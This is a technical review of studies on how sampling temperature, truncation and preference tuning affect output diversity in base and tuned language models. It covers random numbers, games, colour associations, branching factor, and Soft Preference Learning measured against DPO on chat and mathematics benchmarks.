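Tuned models differ in which number they give most often, and the base model's answers do not predict it. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B answers 17 about 18% of the time, while the tuned version answers 15 in 99.3% of cases and 17 in about 0.03%. Tuning also made most of these models much less likely to answer 10 or 20. Base models give these numbers at about the rate expected by chance, while the typical tuned model gives them at 6% of that rate.

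The tuned Gemma model gives 17 a probability of 99.96%. If each number were a single token and the other 29 shared the remainder equally, 17 would still come up 90% of the time at T = 2. The temperature would have to rise to about 16 before 17 was only twice as likely as any other number. These estimates are rough because many models write numbers digit by digit and, as Ansari points out, the temperature then acts on each digit separately.

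In milder cases, raising the temperature within the ordinary range restores some diversity. For Qwen3 0.6B, which Ansari also ran in its normal chat format, the most common number's share of valid answers fell from 58% at T = 0.7 to 36% at T = 1. However, at T = 0.7 the model put only about 15% of its probability on valid answers, meaning bare numbers in the right range.

### Where the added entropy goes

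West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, directly tested how temperature affects random number generation. They compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four tuned versions of each. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three came from Tulu, an open training recipe, after its SFT, DPO and final reinforcement learning stages.

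Each model was asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The tuned models' χ² values, which measure departure from an even spread, were roughly ten or more times those of the base models. Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time, and the SFT model was the least skewed of the four. The base models also chose 7 more than any other number, so tuning may have exaggerated an existing preference. The 70-billion-parameter models, both base and tuned, spread their answers less evenly than the smaller ones.

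West and Potts then checked whether the base models did better only because they had more entropy. They sampled the smaller tuned models at T = 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and compared each one with its base model at the lowest temperature where its next-token entropy at least matched the base model's. Every tuned model was still further from an even spread than the base model. West and Potts conclude that the higher temperature pushed probability onto invalid answers instead of evening out the numbers.

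An invented model shows how this can happen. At T = 1 it answers 7 with a probability of 90% and splits 9.9% equally among the other ten numbers. The last 0.1% is spread over 100,000 tokens that are not valid answers:

| T | Share of 7 among valid answers | Invalid outputs | Draws needed per valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 25% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 49% | 84% | 6 |
| 3 | 31% | 98.6% | 70 |
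| 5 | 20% | 99.8% | 508 |

At T = 1.5 the entropy is already 6.5 bits, more than the 3.5 bits of an even choice among eleven numbers, yet two thirds of the model's valid answers are still 7.

Matching the entropy of all tokens is therefore a poor way to choose a temperature for this task, and the check does not rule out that a higher temperature would have worked. In the invented model, the share of 7 among valid answers keeps falling towards one in eleven as the temperature rises. Someone who discards invalid outputs can therefore get as close to an even spread as they like, if they can draw enough samples. When answers are one token long, they can avoid the extra draws by restricting the sampler to the eleven valid tokens.

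An even spread does not guarantee randomness, though. When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in one reply, the tuned models' output became much more even, and at 70 billion parameters the three Tulu versions had lower χ² values than the base model. This was largely because the tuned models avoided repeats. Ten random numbers from 0 to 10 contain no repeats only about once in 650 tries, but every tuned model most often produced no repeats. The base models most often produced three, as a random process does.

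### Games and short poems

Predictability has a cost in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent who can guess the next move will win. West and Potts had each model play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that could see the model's next-token probabilities and played the best reply to its most likely move. They also tested a version of hide-and-seek in which the model chose a hiding place and the program searched the likeliest one. All models played at T = 1 without truncation. The scores are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

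| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |
| Perfectly random | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

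The base models did best in every column, but their play was still far from random. In rock-paper-scissors, they typically gave their most likely move a probability near 50%, while the larger Llama-Instruct model put almost all the probability on one move in some rounds. Tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

West and Potts did not try raising the temperature in the games, but doing so should help, because the best strategy is to choose evenly among the moves and a program can ignore any output that is not a legal move. Counting only legal moves, a model that plays rock 90% of the time at T = 1 and splits the rest equally between paper and scissors would play rock 68% of the time at T = 2 and 47% at T = 5.

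The same researchers had people compare pairs of four-line poems by the 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model, with 15 poems on each of four topics. On every topic, the base model wrote the poem judged most original but not the one judged most pleasant. People's overall preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, which fits the idea that preference data rewards agreeable writing over surprising writing. But the comparison covered only 60 poems and did not test whether a higher temperature would make the tuned models more original.

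### When the answers should not be equally likely

In most uses, some short answers should be more common than others, so the fixed order matters here. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on several such targets. Told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls at T = 1, and it switched to B when they swapped the percentages. The ranking was right, but the gap between the options was far too large. On some targets, the scores of the top two tokens differed by more than 14. At T = 2, the highest setting OpenAI's API allows, a gap of 14 still leaves odds of about 1,100 to 1. Jang and colleagues calculate that a 70/30 split would need a temperature near 17, higher than the T = 10 in the earlier 80/20 example.

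The gap ranged from 3.75 to more than 16 across targets. A temperature that suited one prompt would probably be wrong for the next.

GPT-4o could write out the distributions it failed to sample from. When Jang and colleagues prompted it for the probabilities in a single reply, the average distance from the target was 0.03, compared with 0.52 when they prompted it for one draw at a time. Temperature cannot make use of this ability because it acts only on the scores of the next token.

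The same problem appears when researchers use models in place of survey respondents. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of people and asked it to answer multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys. In 57% of the combinations of person and question that they tested repeatedly, it gave the same answer in all 50 calls. Over 20 questions, raising T to 1.5 added 0.07 nats of entropy (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and reduced the total variation distance from the real survey results by only 0.015. At T = 1, that distance was 0.46 over the full set of 100 questions. The GPT-4o experiments did not include a base model.

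*UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores how well a model's samples match a target distribution, reports more favourable results. Its temperature test covered three models at five settings, and the stronger models improved substantially as the temperature rose. Ministral-3 3B, a small model, did best at T = 1 on one type of task and at T = 1.2 on another. *UnpredictaBench* attributes this to weaker models giving more answers outside the permitted range as the temperature rises. The test did not measure whether any of the models matched a base model.

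### Colours, animals and politicians

People disagree about which colour goes with a word like "obligation", but each person is fairly consistent in their own choice. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested whether models can reproduce both patterns. They used ten open models with 7 billion parameters, arranged in five pairs, most of them an instruction-tuned model and a preference-tuned relative. Llama 2, the only true base model, gave so many invalid answers that they left it out of the results for both tasks. The study therefore compares tuned models with people and with other tuned models.

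Murthy and colleagues asked models for the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, as a six-digit colour code. They simulated 150 people per model and took two answers from each. They simulated people either by raising the temperature from the default (between 0.7 and 1, depending on the model family) to 1.5 or 2, or by keeping the default and putting different text before the question. The text was a persona with an age, home town and occupation, an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, or such a sentence with its words scrambled.

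Their measure compares how much one person's two answers differ with how much that person's answers differ from everyone else's:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \frac{\left|\Delta E_{\mathrm{internal}}(s) - \Delta E_{\mathrm{population}}(s)\right|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here n is the number of people and ΔE is the perceived difference between two colours. A high score means that individuals hold distinct views. The human score was 15.82, and no model came near it at any temperature or with any prompt. In a regression over all the models, the coefficients were 0.29 for changing the prompt and 0.09 for changing the temperature, both tiny compared with the human score. The comparison with people is not exact, because they chose from 88 colour samples on a screen, while the models had to write a colour code.

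Raising the temperature was bound to do badly on this measure because all 150 simulated people in the temperature conditions were the same model with the same prompt. At any temperature, two answers from one "person" should differ, on average, as much as two answers from different people. The score can still rise a little because the formula counts random scatter in either direction. The result is therefore good evidence that a higher temperature cannot make one model answer like a population of different people, but much weaker evidence about how varied the colours became.

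The second task asked which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. A clustering model used the answers to estimate the probability that a simulated population held more than one concept of each word. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most language models were well below that, and only a few of those without preference tuning reached the human level. The regression coefficient for temperature was −0.018, so higher temperatures were associated with slightly less diversity, if anything. The coefficient for changing the prompt was 0.019.

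Preference-tuned models were generally less varied than their partners on the colour and similarity tasks, but the Gemma pair was an exception on both. When Murthy and colleagues varied the temperature on the colour task, the preference-tuned Gemma model was no less varied than its partner.

Invalid answers also became more common in these short-answer tasks at high temperatures and when the prompt contained unrelated text. At some high settings, too few valid answers remained to analyse. Murthy and colleagues conclude that such noise mostly adds incoherence rather than meaningful diversity. Filtering out malformed answers would not fully solve the problem, because any six hexadecimal digits specify a colour. A randomly scrambled code would therefore pass the filter even if its colour had nothing to do with the word.

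Raising the temperature can close the diversity gap in short answers when every valid answer should be equally likely and a program can discard invalid ones, although the temperature required may be far above what an API allows. But if the full list of valid answers is known, an ordinary random number generator can choose evenly among them without a model. A model is useful when the right proportions are uneven or unknown, as with colours and opinions, and there a higher temperature makes the answers more evenly distributed without moving them towards those proportions.

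## Why moderate temperatures change tuned models so little

Changes in temperature and truncation tend to affect tuned models less than base models when they write longer answers. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, attribute this to tuning, which reduces the number of plausible next tokens. If one token has nearly all the probability at a step, it still does after a small change in temperature.

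### The branching factor

Yang and colleagues call the effective number of plausible next tokens the branching factor. For answers of N tokens to a prompt x, it is

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\right)$$

where H is the entropy of the whole answer in nats. Suppose a model writes texts of two tokens and has two equally likely choices at each step. It can produce four equally likely texts, so H is log 4 and B is 2. A model with four equally likely first tokens and only one way to continue after each also has a branching factor of 2, because the measure averages over the steps.

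Yang and colleagues estimated B from 50 answers per prompt, sampled at T = 1 and top-p = 0.9. For short answers, they computed the entropy over the tokens kept by top-p at every step. For long ones, they used the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model produced, which approaches the same value as the text gets longer. Because 50 samples miss some rare continuations, the researchers treat the absolute values as lower bounds and put more trust in the ratio between a base model and its tuned version. The estimates also leave out the tokens that top-p removes, which gain most when the temperature rises.

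"How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon" compares base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on exam questions, news, stories and other tasks. It measures the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. At the start of an answer, this was about 12 for base models and 1.2 for tuned ones. Over whole answers, it was usually two to five times as high for base models as for tuned ones.

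A branching factor of 1.2 is very low, but answers can still differ. It could describe a text in which nine steps out of ten have one plausible token and the tenth has about six. Over 100 tokens, 1.2 compounds to about 83 million effective answers, though most may be rewordings of each other.

In both base and tuned models, the branching factor usually falls as the text gets longer. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's answer with random ones. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model continued. They conclude that conditioning on its own text narrows a model's options, and that tuning lowers the initial branching factor and makes its early decline steeper.

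Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) sometimes reduces diversity more than preference tuning does. In one openly released series of models, the branching factor on story prompts fell from 4.05 in the base model to 2.35 after SFT, and then only to 2.17 after either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF. SFT also caused the larger drop in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, 42.3% against 20.5% for DPO. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO caused the larger drop, 25.6% against 14.9% for SFT.

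Yang and colleagues suspect that tuning mostly steers a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", after which even a base model has few plausible continuations. They had the base version of Llama 3 70B write answers, with a small tuned model supplying a word wherever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor dropped after them. If this explanation is right, a higher temperature would have little effect on the rest of an answer unless it changed the opening.

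### Exam scores at T = 0.6 and T = 1

Yang and colleagues then tested whether a low branching factor makes a model less sensitive to its sampling settings. They used 200 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and averaged the scores over 64 trials. The models reasoned in writing before they answered. These are the percentages of correct answers, with the relative drop from the first column of scores to the last:

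| Model | T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 | T = 1, no truncation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0 | 72.0 | 63.5 | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 78.5 | 77.5 | 75.9 | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0 | 47.0 | 37.0 | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 63.0 | 57.5 | 50.5 | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 66.3 | 62.7 | 59.7 | 10.0% |

The last model is a Llama trained to reason at length. Yang and colleagues summarize the change as typically less than 10% for tuned models and up to 31% for base models. This understates the sensitivity of the tuned models, since one of the three lost almost 20%, slightly more than the larger base model did. But each tuned Llama was less sensitive than its base model.

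The branching factor may predict sensitivity better than whether a model has been tuned, though five models are too few to settle this. On these questions at T = 0.6, it was 1.31 for both the 70-billion-parameter base model and the tuned 8-billion-parameter model, and both lost just under 20%. The most sensitive model had the highest branching factor, 1.35. The reasoning model is an exception, because its branching factor was lower than that of the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama (1.23 against 1.28) but its drop was larger.

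The experiment measures accuracy, which is a poor stand-in for diversity. A model could write 64 different derivations that all end in the same correct option, and its score would not show the variety. A base model's score could also fall because a higher temperature adds mistakes without adding useful variety.

The scores do show that some tuned models can sample at T = 1 without losing much accuracy, which is a reason to try higher temperatures on them. Yang and colleagues describe moving from near-greedy settings to high temperatures, but T = 1, the highest temperature they tested, only samples from the model's trained probabilities.

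They nevertheless conclude that adjusting the temperature is unlikely to restore diversity without severely reducing quality. As evidence that unlikely paths are worse, they cite an experiment in which they cut off the reasoning model's answers after 25 or 200 tokens and sampled new endings. Accuracy dropped sharply. But a new ending sampled from the same model at the same settings should lead to a correct answer as often, on average, as an ordinary sample does. Something else in the procedure, such as the choice of openings, must have caused the drop, so the experiment is weak evidence about temperature.

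The branching factor can't support the conclusion on its own either. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that chooses evenly between two near-synonyms and then continues the same way, so its branching factor at that step is 2 but its answers hardly differ. Another model might choose one token 99% of the time and otherwise start a different text. Its branching factor at that step is only about 1.06, yet a large enough sample would contain two very different answers. When Yang and colleagues compared the branching factor with a count of distinct word sequences, the correlation was positive for some models and tasks, negative for others and sometimes absent.

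### Ten answers from Qwen3-14B

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured diversity directly and reached the stronger conclusion that changing the sampling settings cannot undo the loss. It sampled ten answers, each limited to 40 tokens, to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. It then grouped the answers by spelling, putting two in the same group if at least 40% of the letter pairs found in either one occurred in both.

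For 200 questions, these are the share whose ten answers all fell into one group and the average number of groups:

| Qwen3-14B | Settings | One group only | Average groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | T = 1 | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Tuned | T = 1 | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Tuned | T = 1, top-p 0.95 | 30.0% | 3.55 |
| Tuned | T = 1, top-p 0.9 | 33.5% | 3.40 |
| Tuned | T = 0.7 | 30.0% | 2.96 |

All three sampling alternatives narrow the distribution, so they should leave diversity unchanged or reduce it, and they did. This test was therefore very unlikely to show that sampling closes the large gap between the base and the tuned model.

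Liu did go above T = 1 in a smaller test elsewhere in the paper, with 50 questions and five answers to each:

| Temperature | One group only | Average groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62% | 1.56 |
| 0.7 | 46% | 1.88 |
| 1 | 42% | 2.16 |
| 1.5 | 38% | 2.42 |

Here diversity rises with each increase in temperature. Liu fairly concludes that a higher temperature reduces the sameness without eliminating it, which is more cautious than his claim that the sameness cannot be undone. But the change from T = 1 to T = 1.5 is only two questions out of 50, which could easily be chance. The test also did not include a base model for comparison or check whether the extra groups contained sensible answers. Misspelled or garbled text would also have formed new groups.

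The length limit affected the result more than the temperature did. When Liu let the tuned Qwen model write up to 200 tokens instead of 40, still at T = 1, the share of questions with only one group fell from 32% to 8%. He attributes part of this drop to the measure, since longer answers tend to share a smaller proportion of their letter pairs. Over the full set of 790 questions, 79% had only one group when similarity was measured with text embeddings, compared with 40% when it was measured by spelling. Many answers differed in wording but had much the same content.

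Qwen3-14B was also an extreme case. Under the same procedure, the tuned Mistral 7B had only one group on 1.0% of questions and averaged 7.87 groups. In Zephyr, a version of Mistral 7B with SFT and DPO, the average went from 9.28 in the base model to 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after DPO. Its average entropy per token fell proportionally more, from 1.175 to 0.776 nats. This is equivalent to a drop from about 3.2 to 2.2 effective next tokens, which still leaves alternatives that a higher temperature can make more likely. We therefore could not infer much about models like these from a failure to restore diversity in Qwen.

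### Does tuning make temperature useless?

The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* goes further than Liu, calling temperature "useless" after preference tuning because the distribution is "the same at all temperatures". It attributes this to flattened logits, the token scores that are divided by the temperature.

Taken literally, this is wrong. A change in temperature changes the probabilities whenever two tokens have different scores. Flat scores would also make a model's choices more varied, whereas a tuned model usually has one token far ahead of the others. But the claim is close to the truth over the range of temperatures that people normally use. Suppose a tuned model starts its answer with one particular word 99% of the time at T = 1, and otherwise with one alternative:

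| Temperature | Share of the alternative | Chance of seeing it in 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.14% | 2% |
| 1 | 1% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 52% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 78% |

Someone who compares 16 answers at T = 0.7 with 16 at T = 1 will probably see no difference in the opening, but they probably will at T = 2. Truncation can hide the difference even then, because top-p = 0.9, applied after the temperature as is usual, discards the alternative opening until T reaches about 2.1. In a real model, a long answer may also become incoherent before the useful alternative becomes common.

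Diversity measurements at moderate temperatures are consistent with this. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compared an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained to write more varied stories. The instruction-tuned model at T = 1.2 was still much less diverse than the variety-trained model at T = 0.8. Part of that gap is expected, because one of the two diversity measures was also the reward used to train the variety-trained model. Raising that model's temperature slightly increased the variety of names, styles and tones but hardly changed the variety of genres.

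Moderate temperature changes may have little effect on base models too, even if they affect tuned models less. Karouzos and colleagues sampled the Olmo 3 base model at T = 1 with top-p = 0.7, its recommended settings, and at T = 0.6 with top-p = 0.95. The mean embedding distance was 11% lower at the second setting, a small difference compared with the drop that tuning caused. This comparison understates the effect of temperature because the looser top-p increases diversity, which partly offsets the lower temperature.

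*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled 15 answers per prompt over a wider range of temperatures, from 0.2 to 2, and found that diversity increased with temperature. However, having the model think in a mixture of languages at T = 1 produced about as much diversity as thinking in English at T = 2.

A better objection to raising the temperature is that the added variety may not be worth the loss in quality. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) sampled 64 answers per prompt from the tuned Qwen2.5 3B and grouped them by meaning. On a typical open-ended prompt, nearly all 64 fell into one group, while the base model's answers were diverse. Raising the temperature added some diversity but reduced quality by more, for a net loss of 0.64 points on a 10-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.37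 to 0.93), as judged by a language model. They did not test other remedies, including min-p, and do not conclude that the lost diversity is irrecoverable.

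## A DPO-trained Mistral model heated until its text breaks down

Slocum and colleagues raised the temperature of a preference-tuned model until almost everything it wrote was nonsense. They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it further with DPO on HH-RLHF. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Training ran for 5,000 steps of eight comparisons each, about 40,000 in all, with β = 0.1.

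They compared raising this model's sampling temperature with their own method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), which weights entropy separately in DPO training and so builds in a sequence-level temperature. SPL requires training a new model for each temperature, and they trained models for temperatures from 1, which is ordinary DPO, to 11.

### Stories about Dr. Amelia

One prompt asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. Both T = 1 stories in the paper are about a Dr. Amelia looking after her father. In one he can no longer care for himself, and in the other he recovers miraculously. In a third story, from Slocum and colleagues' conference slides, Dr. Amelia holds her ailing grandmother's hand.

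The paper also prints two stories sampled at T = 1.4. In the first, a Dr. Amari spots her sister, who has lung cancer, in a crowded waiting room. The phrasing is odd but the story is readable, and both the name and the relative are new. The second is about Dr. Amelia again, who "felded" a sibling's hand in an airport departure lounge. Its last sentence becomes incoherent, with invented words such as "dmermiment", a stray Chinese character and fragments of computer code.

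At a temperature of 2, SPL produced one story about a Dr. Alanna and her mother and another about a Dr. Emma Hughes and her sister. The words are all real, but the plots are somewhat incoherent. In the second story, a character named Brenden appears without explanation, and it is unclear whether he is the doctor's estranged brother.

All seven doctors are women, and all seven stories are about illness or frailty in the family. In these few examples, neither kind of temperature changed the basic plot.

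Slocum and colleagues also measured three features over 100 generated stories: the share of doctors who were women, the share named Amelia, and the average number of invalid words. Their bar chart does not print the values, but they report that T = 1.4 and SPL at 2 increased variety by similar amounts, while T = 1.4 produced many invalid words and SPL far fewer. Counting invalid words understates the damage because it misses real words in a senseless order, which the broken story also contains.

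### Where each sampler breaks down

For the main experiment, Slocum and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 500 HH-RLHF prompts that they had kept out of training. They raised the temperature in steps with four samplers and stopped where, beyond the last step, answers were nearly always incoherent strings of tokens:

| Sampler | Lowest temperature above 1 | Highest temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1.1 | 1.5 |
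| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Top-k, k = 180 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Min-p, threshold 0.1 | 1.3 | 4 |

The order makes sense if the sampler applies the temperature before it truncates, as is usual. Top-p then fails at a lower temperature because heating flattens the distribution, so more tokens are needed to reach 90% of the probability. In the invented story model from earlier, top-p = 0.9 excludes every bad token at T = 1.3 but includes about 30,000 of them at T = 1.5. Top-k never includes more than 180 tokens, but it keeps all 180 even where only two or three make sense, and their probabilities become more equal as the temperature rises.

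Min-p keeps the text coherent up to the highest temperatures because its cutoff depends on the top token's probability. At a threshold of 0.1, a token survives if its probability before heating was at least 0.1^T times the top token's. This minimum is 3.2% of the top token's probability at T = 1.5, 1% at T = 2 and only 0.01% at T = 4. After heating, each surviving token is at least a tenth as likely as the top token, so even min-p fails once enough bad tokens pass the cutoff.

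These limits are probably above the point of coherence collapse, where most answers become unreadable, because "nearly always" is stricter than "most". Slocum and colleagues don't give the share of readable answers at each temperature, so the collapse point is unknown. Plain sampling could already ruin a two-sentence answer at T = 1.4, as the broken doctor story shows.

A sampler that still produces coherent text at T = 4 does not necessarily give more variety than one whose text breaks down above T = 1.5, because truncation removes some of the variety that a higher temperature adds.

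### Nine comparisons of quality and diversity

Slocum and colleagues measured quality in three ways:

- **Arena-Hard.** This benchmark has 500 queries, mostly about programming, business and software. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged how often an answer beat one from an early version of GPT-4.
- **Average reward.** A separate reward model, trained on HH-RLHF, scored the answers to the held-out prompts.
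- **Cross-entropy.** This is high when the reference model, the one DPO started from, finds the answers unlikely.

They also measured diversity in three main ways. The first was the mean embedding distance between the 16 answers. For the second, GPT-4o-mini rated how much the answers agreed logically, and the researchers subtracted that rating from 5 to score disagreement. For the third, GPT-4o-mini rated the diversity of content among four answers at a time, on a scale from 1 to 5.

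Pairing each quality measure with each diversity measure gives nine frontiers. SPL beat plain temperature on all nine and beat every truncation method on six. On the other three, at least one truncation method matched or beat SPL.

The evidence that SPL beats plain temperature is convincing for this model, although the nine comparisons are far from independent because many of them use the same answers. The evidence that it beats truncation is weaker, because Slocum and colleagues used one recommended cutoff for each method, and another might have done better. They acknowledge that min-p with a raised temperature can compete with SPL.

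The content rating fell at the highest temperatures while embedding distance kept rising. Logical disagreement also rose with every temperature increase, but the same judge's ratings for surface form and perspective dipped. Slocum and colleagues found that the judge often rated low-quality answers as less diverse, which is reasonable because four nonsensical answers have little content to differ in.

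Raising the temperature past that turning point lowers quality without adding content diversity, so there is no reason to do it. Yet the same settings score as the most diverse of all on embedding distance. That error should favour plain temperature, which produces the most nonsense, but SPL still scored higher on embedding distance.

The quality measures are also imperfect. Arena-Hard tests software questions, while the diversity scores come from general chat prompts, so each point on that frontier combines two different kinds of task. Cross-entropy penalises nonsense, but it also penalises good answers that the reference model would rarely give, so it partly penalises diversity itself.

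The frontiers included neither a base model nor the instruction-tuned Mistral model from before DPO, and that instruction-tuned model may already have lost much of its base model's variety. The experiment can therefore rank ways of increasing one DPO model's diversity, but it can't show how much of the lost diversity any of them restored. It also covers only one 7-billion-parameter model, trained with LoRA. A model with heavier preference tuning might start with less varied output and stay coherent at higher temperatures, as Yang and colleagues' results at lower temperatures suggest.

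### Political opinions from broken text

Slocum and colleagues ran a smaller test with the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of political statements. Each model wrote 32 open-ended responses to each of 60 statements, and GPT-4o-mini scored each response from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The researchers then computed the standard deviation of the 32 scores for each statement.

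For the median statement, DPO at T = 1.4 and SPL at 2 had similar standard deviations, both higher than ordinary DPO's. On this measure alone, raising DPO's sampling temperature restored about as much diversity of opinion as SPL did.

The printed responses make that result hard to trust. One statement is that class divides people more than nationality does. The T = 1 response compares the two and received a 2. The T = 1.4 response, which received a 4, starts readably but has code fragments in its second sentence and ends in a string of unrelated words. The different score may reflect a different opinion from the model or a guess by the judge, and the standard deviation counts either as diversity.

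Some responses at T = 1.4 stayed largely intact. One about supporting one's country, right or wrong, is readable except for two intrusions that look like website error messages. It scored 1 and the T = 1 response scored 2, though both make much the same argument for loyalty that remains critical. Some of the measured spread may therefore come from the judge, even when the text is readable.

SPL's response to the statement about class is coherent on the surface, but it includes a barely intelligible sentence attributed to the writer Frantz Fanon, with a page number. A search for non-words would miss this kind of quality loss in fluent text.

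### Hard mathematics problems with many attempts

Mathematics offers a cleaner test because a program can check the answers, and nonsense gets no credit. For this test, Slocum and colleagues used a second model, a Mistral 7B base model that had gone through SFT on UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations. They applied DPO with LoRA on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, then sampled 128 answers to each of 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They did the same for the harder MATH dataset.

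They scored the answers by best-of-N accuracy, the share of problems for which at least one of N answers is correct. They grouped MATH problems by the benchmark's own difficulty levels. For GSM8K, they counted a problem as easy if Mistral's instruction-tuned model needed at most 4 attempts to solve it and as hard if it needed more than 64.

These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Problems | Attempts | DPO, T = 1 | DPO, T = 1.1 | DPO, T = 1.2 | SPL, 1.1 | SPL, 1.2 |
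|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 1 | 34.2 | 26.4 | 15.6 | 24.3 | 21.9 |
| GSM8K, easy | 128 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 92.9 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| GSM8K, medium | 128 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 63.9 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K, hard | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K, hard | 128 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 21.7 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH, easy | 128 | 92.8 | 94.5 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 86.1 |
| MATH, medium | 128 | 69.1 | 62.7 | 46.9 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
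| MATH, hard | 128 | 28.0 | 30.6 | 21.3 | 29.2 | 31.9 |

A slightly higher temperature helped on hard problems, but only with many attempts. On hard GSM8K problems, T = 1.1 was slightly behind T = 1 after 16 attempts and three points ahead after 64. On medium problems, T = 1.1 was worse throughout. T = 1.2 did poorly in nearly every comparison and solved fewer than half as many hard GSM8K problems as T = 1, even though its answers are far from complete nonsense.

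The gains are small in absolute terms. Each group has at most 200 problems, so a five-point improvement comes from at most about ten of them.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

Suppose heating raises p from 0.5% to 1% on a hard problem and lowers it from 30% to 20% on an easy one. With a single attempt, the loss on the easy problem outweighs the gain on the hard one. With 128 attempts, the chance of solving the hard problem rises from 47% to 72%, and the easy one is still practically certain to be solved.

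The hard GSM8K results show something similar within a single group. At T = 1, the average success rate per attempt was 1.43%. If every problem had that same rate, 128 attempts would solve 84% of them, but they solved only 49%, so the successes must have clustered on some of the problems. At T = 1.1, the average rate fell to 1.24%, but 54% of the problems had at least one correct answer, so there were fewer successes spread over more problems. This helps someone who can generate 128 answers and check them, but not someone who reads only one.

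Ordinary DPO also produced many repeats. After 128 attempts, 30% to 40% of its solutions duplicated an earlier one. Both kinds of temperature reduced the repetition, and SPL produced 17% more distinct solutions than DPO on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH. On hard GSM8K problems, SPL did as well in 84 attempts as DPO did in 128.

SPL's advantage over plain temperature was less consistent than on the chat frontiers. At a setting of 1.1, it led on hard GSM8K problems but trailed on hard MATH problems. At 1.2, it was the best method on hard MATH problems but did worse than ordinary DPO on hard GSM8K problems. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p to both methods, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on hard MATH problems. They suggest that temperatures just above 1 give enough diversity for this task and do so little damage that min-p can repair it.

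### Other tests of a trained-in temperature

Slocum and colleagues also tested SPL on multiple-choice questions, using only the probabilities of the letters A to D. DPO made the model overconfident, meaning it put more probability on its chosen letter than its accuracy justified. SPL reduced the overconfidence, and at higher settings the model was better calibrated than the SFT model it came from. Ordinary temperature should be able to do much of this without retraining, because the choice of a letter is a single token, and the researchers describe token-level temperature as effective for such choices.

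SPL models with settings slightly above 1 were also somewhat more accurate than DPO. If the letter is the whole answer, raising DPO's temperature could not produce this gain, because temperature never changes which letter is most likely. SPL training therefore probably does more than reproduce a DPO model sampled at a higher temperature, and its lead on the chat frontiers may not come from sequence-level temperature alone.

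Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, arrived at the same training objective but mostly used it to make a Mistral 7B model less varied. They tried what this report calls trained-in temperatures, from 0.8 to 1.2. With a trained-in temperature of 1.2, sampling at T = 1 gave a Self-BLEU of 0.25, compared with 0.33 for ordinary DPO, so the wording was more diverse.

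The best task scores came from settings below 1. The score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 28.8 with DPO to 30.7 at a setting of 0.95. The GSM8K score rose from 26.4 to 28.8 at 0.9, with an uncertainty of about two points either way. These results fit the mathematics table, where extra diversity almost always lowered the success rate of a single attempt.

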